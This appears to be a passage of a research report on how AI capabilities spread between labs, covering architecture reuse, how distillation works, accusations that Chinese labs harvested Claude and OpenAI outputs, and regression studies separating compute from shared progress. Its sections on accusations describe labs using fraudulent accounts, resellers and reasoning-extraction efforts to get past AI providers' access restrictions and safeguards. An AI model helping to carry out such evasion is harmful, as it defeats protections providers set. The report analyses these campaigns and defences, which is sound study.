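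Epoch AI was right to be unsure how much weight to give this. Cedar's model could have picked up the phrase from web pages that people wrote with Alder's model, or both labs might have bought data from the same contractor. An output test can detect influence by any of these routes but can't distinguish between them.

### Copying weights and copying a design

A developer can copy a model's architecture without using any of its weights. Moonshot did so with Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025 with a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3:

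| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters in use for each token | 37 billion | 33 billion |
| Experts, the parts it chooses between, per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads, which compare words in parallel | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot ran its own experiments and then chose different numbers of experts and attention heads than DeepSeek had. It trained the model from randomly initialized weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's published design saved Moonshot some of the cost of finding a good architecture, but Moonshot still had to pay for the whole training run and assemble its own data.

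Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and launched it in March 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Cursor therefore avoided the cost of design and initial training, and could use its own compute to make the model better at programming. Moonshot had built K2.5 by training K2 further, so Composer 2 also inherited the architecture that K2 had largely taken from DeepSeek.

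A family tree built from declared parent models doesn't show that Kimi K2 and Composer 2 draw on other labs' work. Kimi K2 has no parent on Hugging Face because Moonshot trained it from scratch, although its configuration file lists the architecture under DeepSeek-V3's name. Composer 2 isn't on Hugging Face because Cursor didn't publish its weights. Researchers have to read configuration files and technical reports to trace a design, and even then a match in layers and experts doesn't show who thought of the design first.

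### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. At each position in a text, the student's training minimizes

L = −Σ_v p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Tuesday.

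A rival that uses a closed model usually sees only the text. It has to set p(v) to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and to 0 for all others, which turns the formula into ordinary training on written examples. The rival loses some information from each token but can partly compensate by collecting more answers. The industry also calls this distillation.

To train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, a developer first writes or collects questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve, and sends them to the teacher. It then discards bad answers. If it sends 10,000 mathematics problems four times each and the teacher is right 70 percent of the time, it can check the final answers and keep 28,000 of the 40,000. For writing or research tasks with no single right answer, it may need people or another model to grade the answers. Finally, it trains the student on the questions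 and the remaining answers.

Filtering removes problems the teacher never solves, so the student gets no examples of how to solve them. This is one reason distillation is better for catching up with a leader than for overtaking it.

Developers also use stronger models in ways that fit the term "distillation" less well. A strong model can write practice tasks for a student model or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student then learns by trial and error, and the rival developer training it gets the stronger model's judgement of what a good answer looks like.

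### How much it saves

The best public experiment comes from DeepSeek itself. In January 2025 it used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. At around 5,000 tokens each, this was about 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount next to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek had used to train V3, the model beneath R1. Epoch AI compared the results on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for school students, MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

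| Model | Parameters in use for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores only 10 points lower than the largest on MATH, but 44 points lower on AIME. Judging by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's knowledge a very small model can absorb. The largest student is also closer in size to R1 than one might expect of a distilled model, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

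Epoch AI describes this experiment as using R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 written examples, which makes the results more relevant to closed models than Epoch AI's description suggests. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's answers. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA. When fine-tuned on R1's answers instead, it scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent.

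Epoch AI expressed the benefit in compute by estimating how much more initial training a model would need to do as well without distillation. The estimate was several times as much for GPQA, but hundreds of times or more for MATH. This gap suggests that the result depends mostly on the choice of test, so Epoch AI looked for distilled models that kept about 95 percent of the original's performance across many tests. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and in direct comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

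From these examples, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can give a model a broad range of abilities for several times less compute. One example measures tokens and the other measures parameters, and neither converts neatly into training compute. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, are often weaker at recalling facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

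Training on a rival's answers also teaches a model only so much about long tasks. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert's view that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many environments, because it has to learn from its own mistakes. A lab that copies a rival's answers still has to build or buy those environments and run the training. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-author on the ATOM report, told MarketWatch that concerns about distillation are largely overblown, since it is only a small part of the training process. But it can still account for much of a model's improvement, as the 4 billion tokens from R1 did for Qwen.

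### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, using resellers because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

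Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and shared infrastructure. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, a rival could begin learning from a new Claude model about a day after its release, though training on the answers would take much longer.

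OpenAI and Google made similar complaints at about the same time. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, and that Google had documented attempts against Gemini.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. Its later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave a much higher figure for Alibaba and accused seven Chinese labs in all. It included totals for five of them. They cover different periods, so the last column converts them into daily averages:

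| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek ranks third by total but second by daily average, though Anthropic may have measured it during two unusually busy weeks. SenseTime, one of the other two labs, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so a count of its own requests would leave out much of what it collected. MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to record its customers' exchanges with American models.

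The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a lab learned. Epoch AI, using Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, estimated that 10 million exchanges would have given MiniMax about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. By the same guess, Alibaba would have received about 1.5 trillion. Many of these tokens would be repeats, because in a long task each request usually contains the whole conversation so far.

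Many of the exchanges also had other purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, but Anthropic established only that it saved at least some of the results. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model architecture and reinforcement-learning environments. A lab that uses Claude as a programmer gets a useful tool, perhaps at a low price, but this is different from learning how Claude works.

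Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. It competes with the labs it accused, and it has cited distillation to argue for export controls on chips. It published totals and descriptions of the campaigns without the logs that would let outsiders check them. The logs would be strong evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic said that Alibaba's transcripts went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that it had found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it didn't say how large those gains were.

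If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, Claude has influenced a great many models that have no recorded connection to it. Models fine-tuned from those Qwen models inherit whatever Alibaba took from Claude, but their recorded lineage starts with Qwen.

### Replies and other evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected American allegations of this kind on 9 September, in response to a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that covered six companies. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, made a similar argument in June after the accusation against Alibaba. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation'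 claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian as calling it an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not answer their request for comment.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and, like other labs, uses it on its own models. It objects to fake accounts, stolen payment details and breaches of its terms. This dispute is about permission, which does not affect whether capability spread.

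The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more relevant to measurement. Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* reported that when American officials accused Moonshot of intellectual-property theft in July, several researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence of distillation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* noted that K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in mathematics and in a British test of hacking ability, and suggested that this could be a sign of distillation. The pattern fits distillation, since a student model learns mainly what its developer asked the teacher model about, but it would also fit a lab that worked hardest on the benchmarks customers look at.

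OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the private reasoning OpenAI's models produce before they answer. OpenAI linked parts of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so even if OpenAI was right about who was responsible, much of the activity probably came too late to affect that model.

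ByteDance could help show how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance had fallen steadily behind Alibaba and Moonshot since then, that would suggest distillation matters a great deal. But ByteDance is one of the richest technology companies in China, and greater spending on compute could hide the ban's effect.

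### What labs have done since

American labs have made their models harder to copy. Anthropic looks for patterns typical of distillation, such as many accounts sending similar prompts, and tries to identify the organization behind them so it can ban all the organization's accounts together. It shares what it finds with other labs and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude also now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training but means honest customers see less of how Claude reached an answer.

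Some safeguards against copying seem to work. Anthropic said Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, after safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's researchers then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One lab's protections may therefore do little to slow a rival if another lab's similarly capable model is easier to copy.

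The most direct sign that safeguards against distillation affect progress came in November, when Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is weak evidence, because it comes from one anonymous source and a lab that is late may prefer to blame its rivals. Still, it suggests that at least one developer had relied on other labs' outputs so much that losing them affected its schedule.

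If Chinese labs slow down over the next year, researchers will find it hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing rivals' outputs to train on. On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The same source expected this to push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and Moonshot feared that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

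### What closed labs take from open models

Developers can also train their models on the outputs of open-weight models. MarketWatch reports that Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch but fine-tuned it partly on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital says other Western labs also use Chinese models as teacher models and sources of training data. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that even Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's outputs, but it had no good way to test these suggestions.

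Anthropic can count requests to Claude because they pass through computers it controls or through cloud companies it works with. Moonshot has no such record for K2.5. A closed lab can download the weights, run the model on its own chips and train on millions of its answers, and Moonshot will see at most the download. The lab can also study the model's design or test its own methods on the weights. It doesn't need fake accounts that someone could detect. Unless it discloses what it did, outsiders can rely only on the output tests, which are unreliable.

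Model family trees show open developers' work reaching thousands of others, and server logs show Chinese labs copying closed American labs. Neither source shows much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take from open models, so counts based on these sources will make the leading closed labs look more self-sufficient than they are.

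## How much of model performance is common to all developers

Papers, job changes and downloads can show that knowledge left a lab, but not how much it improved a rival's models. Researchers can also use a regression to estimate how much of a model's test score is due to its training compute, its release date and its developer. When scores rise by more than compute explains, the gain seems to come from shared knowledge if every developer's models improve at about the same time, and from knowledge kept inside one lab if only that lab's models improve.

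*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found large differences between developers but concluded that the best models owed most of their performance to compute. Some of its compute figures are probably far too high, which weakens the conclusion about compute.

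### Separating compute, date and developer

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as six times a model's parameter count times its number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

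No model can score above 100 percent, so they converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes 1 and 88 percent becomes 2. They then estimated

Y_i = β_0 + β log₁₀(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

where Y_i is the log-odds score of model i and c_i is its training compute. The period effect δ_t is the same for every model released in period t, and the developer effect ν_j is the same for every model from developer j. Whatever remains, ε_i, is specific to the model. There are three periods of nine months to a year, and the effects of the later two are relative to the first. The developer effects are relative to a large group of small developers.

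The slope β came out at 0.789, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The slope also converts the other effects into compute factors. A developer could get the same gain by multiplying its compute by M, where β log₁₀(M) equals the effect, so

M = 10^(effect / β)

The effect for the last period is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of the last. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives a factor of about 60. The same calculation for all ten named developers gives:

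| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 |

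The estimates for the closed labs are very imprecise. Even if the slope were known exactly, the 95 percent interval for OpenAI would run from one-fifth to about 550 times the efficiency of small developers. Anthropic's and xAI's intervals are about as wide. We therefore can't tell from the table whether OpenAI had better methods than Google.

### Shares of the variation

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Companies with good methods often have more compute, so the share credited to each factor depends on which one the researcher counts first. Suppose compute alone explains 40 percent of the variation, developers alone explain 25 percent, and the two together explain 50 percent. Compute then adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second. The Shapley method averages over every order, which here gives compute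 32.5 percent and developers 17.5 percent.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation, developers about 18 percent and release period about 3 percent. The other 47 percent was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten named developers, compute explained 45 percent, developers 14 percent and release period about 5 percent.

The 3 percent is a share of the variation between models in the sample, not the share of progress that is common to all developers. A variable explains little variation if it differs little between the models. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 at most. If every model had come out in the same month, release period would have explained nothing, however much the developers had learned from one another. Methods that everybody already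 used in October 2022, including the transformer, don't count as shared progress, because they help every model in the sample. Griliches made the same point about firms that all draw on one pool of knowledge.

Models from the same company also differed widely. After allowing for compute and date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this must reflect luck and specialization, but some comes from how the researchers assembled the data. They found training-token counts for 211 base models and applied them to 770 entries, most of them further-trained versions of those models. Two versions of one base model get nearly the same compute figure, so other terms in the regression must account for almost any difference in their scores.

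### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

To see what drove progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the highest-scoring model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the highest-scoring model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
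| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, and the last row offsets the contributions of shared and private methods. That row implies that GPT-4.5 used its compute about 44 times less efficiently than Llama 2 did, relative to what the regression predicts from their developers and dates. Much of that gap is more likely due to an error in the compute figure.

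OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study's figure of 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) operations comes from outside estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations, 7 to 32 times less than the study's figure. With 3 × 10^26 operations and the same slope, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.0, and the model-specific part shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.4. Compute is still the largest contributor, but it no longer accounts for the full result.

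Llama 2 is also an odd starting point. It ranks as the best model of its period only because the data for that period lack GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 came out, and outsiders estimate that it used about 25 times as much compute as Llama 2. The apparent 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute therefore comes from comparing a model well behind the frontier with one whose compute is probably overstated.

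Because the outside estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent, and compute contributed 1.5. The scores imply a total rise of 1.8, although the study reports 2.5. But the study lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 operations, which is what the formula yields for all 671 billion of its parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the true figure is about 10^24.5, or 18 times less. With that figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5 of the 1.8, and better methods and data account for most of the gain. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may explain why it came last among the ten developers.

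The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The share was 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because a logarithm has no natural zero. Both match a starting point of about 10^18 operations. With a starting point of 10^21, the same regression would give 62 and 84 percent.

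The study also tracked the smallest model from a named developer that could score at least 15 percent. Google's Flan-UL2 used 10^23.1 operations, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later used only 10^21.4, about 50 times fewer. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The larger model had used about 300 times as much compute as the retraining. Nvidia could make a good small model with so little compute because it had already trained the larger one, and a rival without such a model would not have achieved the 50-fold reduction.

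### Reading the period and developer effects

A regression can detect that models improved together but not why. Suppose someone finds a method with a compute factor of 2, and consider how it might reach the three invented labs:

| What happens | Does knowledge spread between labs? | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| Alder publishes the method and everyone adopts it | Yes | Period effect |
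| All three labs find it separately and keep it secret | No | Period effect |
| Alder finds it and keeps it secret | No | Alder's developer effect |
| Cedar trains on the outputs of Alder's better model | Yes | Cedar's developer effect |

The period effect can include private discoveries that several labs made in parallel. It can also include cases between independent discovery and direct sharing, where a lab rebuilds an advance after seeing only that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

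Developers may also have started preparing their models for the same tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined 56 open models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap disappeared.

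Researchers also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models on the practice material. Those models gained about the same advantage over the other older models as the newer models had shown. The newer models' advantage on these tests therefore came mainly from practice on similar questions, which companies had begun to include in ordinary training. Such practice improves a model's performance on the test, but not necessarily on much else.

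This matches an otherwise puzzling pattern in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Their period effect is 0.702 for the nine months starting in October 2023 and 0.692 for the next nine months, so all the shared progress appears around when developers began training for the tests, and none later. MMLU-Pro was published only in 2024, but it uses the same kind of question, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar problems when they extended their analysis to it. Nobody has yet redone the 809-model regression after giving every model the same practice, so we don't know how much of the 7.5-fold gain would remain.

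The size of the shared gain also depends heavily on which models are in the sample:

| Sample | Last-period effect | Slope | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.692 | 0.789 | 7.5 |
| Ten named developers | 0.307 | 0.885 | 2.2 |
| Their larger models | 0.799 | 0.467 | 51 |
| Their smaller models | 0.257 | 1.096 | 1.7 |

The second and fourth estimates are not statistically different from no progress. The results suggest that developers made some progress in common, but they don't show whether it amounted to a factor of 2 or 50.

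Developer effects are no easier to interpret, because Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's own technology. Distillation from a rival's model can therefore raise the developer effect of the lab that trained the student, instead of the period effect. The clearest case is Microsoft's 60-fold advantage, since its best-known small models, the Phi series, were trained on large amounts of text that OpenAI's models generated. Some of the "secret sauce" attributed to Microsoft in the regression was therefore made at OpenAI, and Microsoft had access to it under a contract.

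For frontier labs, comparing leading developers with each other is more useful than comparing them with small ones. Among the larger models, OpenAI appears about 1.8 times as compute-efficient as Anthropic and 4 times as efficient as Google. Both gaps are much smaller than the 41-fold spread within companies. But a tenfold overestimate of a lab's compute makes the lab look ten times less efficient, and estimates for closed models could easily be wrong by that much.

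The regression also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If Anthropic found an important method in 2024, the resulting gain would count partly toward Anthropic's fixed effect and partly as something specific to its later models.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute figures don't include the extra computation these models use when answering. They report that including these models makes frontier progress depend less on scale. OpenAI's reasoning method is one of the few large secrets that insiders have described, so the study omits a prime example of what it was meant to measure. The study also ends in March 2025, before labs began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much today's frontier models have in common.

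### Which methods produced the gains

Other researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress without dividing it between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms would then account for between 30 and 53 percent of the combined growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected several estimates whose error bars together span a wider range, from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year.

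The most influential estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Whitfill (2025) explained in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this assumption can bias a regression estimate of progress. Labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If labs with better methods scale up more, the regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. If they scale up less, because they can win without doing so, it understates the effect of compute and overstates the rate of progress.

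Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year, and the regression produced estimates of 16.5 or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the link. The exponent for the benefit of more data was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, compared with 0.04 in the work of Ho and colleagues, who may therefore have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this estimate a first pass because the two exponents could differ for other reasons.

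Mertens and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their developer effects absorb any lasting difference in quality between labs. But those effects can't correct for a lab that saves its largest training run for its best new recipe. That would make the slope too steep, and every compute factor depends strongly on the slope. The shared gain is 7.5-fold at the estimated slope, but it would be about 14-fold if the slope were one standard error lower and about 5-fold if it were one standard error higher.

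Experiments avoid these selection problems because the researcher chooses the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. Multiplying gains measured one at a time can therefore overstate how much a lab gains from adopting several methods together.

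The largest efficiency gains depended on scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the switch to the Chinchilla scaling laws contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they made up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

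Google published both advances, so any lab could use them, but labs with more compute gained far more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simple formula to show how this can happen. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality A by training compute T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a published method raises A from 10 to 100. A lab with T = 10 has too little compute to benefit, so its capability stays at 100. A lab with T = 100 has enough compute, and its capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

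Nearly every model in the 809-model regression is a transformer. If transformers gain more from each tenfold increase in compute than LSTMs did, part of the slope attributed to scaling is due to an architecture Google published in 2017. Leading labs may be ahead because they use more compute, while much of what makes that compute productive is common to all labs. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope grew steeper during their study. Their estimates rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and although the change was not statistically significant, the data were too noisy to rule out a real increase.

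The transformer result is uncertain at large scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. They also found little research on how to train large LSTMs well, so better training settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides the best direct test of public knowledge. Patel and Han trained small models from scratch, using combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both was worth a factor of about 15, which is less than the product of the two. All of this gain was available to everyone, because the recipes and datasets were public.

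The 15-fold gain may greatly understate what labs have in common. The models were far too small to benefit from methods that matter mainly at scale, and Patel and Han argue that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible. They also did not test synthetic data, expert-written data or reinforcement learning, where labs now do much of their private work. If data matters as much in frontier models as it did in this experiment, labs could share nearly all their algorithms and still differ a lot, because their best data is private. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones.

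### A regression on rivals' research

None of these studies measures whether one lab's research improves another lab's models. Economists test for this by including rivals' research in the regression. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, developed the standard version, which in simplified form is

ln(Y_it) = a ln(R_it) + b ln(S_it) + c ln(P_it) + f_i + g_t + e_it

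Here Y_it is the output of firm i in year t, and R_it is the research it has accumulated. S_it is its spillover pool, which is other firms' research weighted by how similar their technology is to firm i's. P_it weights the same research by how much those firms compete with firm i for customers. The term f_i absorbs lasting differences between firms, and g_t absorbs changes that affect all firms in a year. The controls cover staff, equipment and conditions in the industry. A positive b means a firm produces more when firms with similar technology do more research.

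Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2013 that a firm's sales were about 1.8 percent higher when other firms working on similar technology had done 10 percent more research, and about 0.4 percent higher when the firm itself had done 10 percent more. They concluded that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

Common shocks are the main threat to this method. Suppose ChatGPT's success persuades investors to give Alder, Birch and Cedar 50 percent more money for research, and each lab then improves through its own work. A researcher who compares their progress will find that each lab does better when its rivals do more research, even if none learned anything from the others. The year effects g_t remove a shock that hits every lab equally, but not one that mainly helps a few similar labs, such as a new kind of chip that suits only those labs' software.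 These labs have large weights in one another's pools, so the shock looks like a spillover between them.

Bloom and colleagues handled this with tax changes. American states change their research tax credits at different times, and a firm's rivals often have laboratories in other states. A credit in Texas makes research cheaper for a rival there but has little direct effect on a firm in Ohio. If the Ohio firm then becomes more productive, the likely reason is the rival's additional research. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) applied the same approach to data through 2015, combining state and federal credits with data on where each firm's inventors worked.

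To run this regression on AI labs, a researcher would need several kinds of data for each lab and each quarter:

- the capability of its best model and the compute used to train it
- the staff and compute it spent on research, separately from the compute it used to serve customers
- the strength of each channel through which it could learn from each rival, such as hires, papers, shared suppliers and distillation
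- events that changed one rival's research without directly affecting the others

Labs keep most of the second item secret, and outsiders can only estimate parts of the first and third. Even with complete records, the dataset would be small. Ten labs over three years would give 120 quarterly observations, whereas Bloom and colleagues had about two decades of data on 705 firms.

The weights cause a further problem. Suppose every lab can learn equally well from every other, with weight w. If T is the total research of all labs, lab i's pool is

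S_i = w(T − R_i)

In any one quarter T is the same for every lab, so the pools differ only because each lab's pool leaves out its own research. The regression can therefore barely separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the lab's own work. It could do so only if labs differed in how much they learned from particular rivals and those differences changed over time, so the method works worst when knowledge spreads most evenly.

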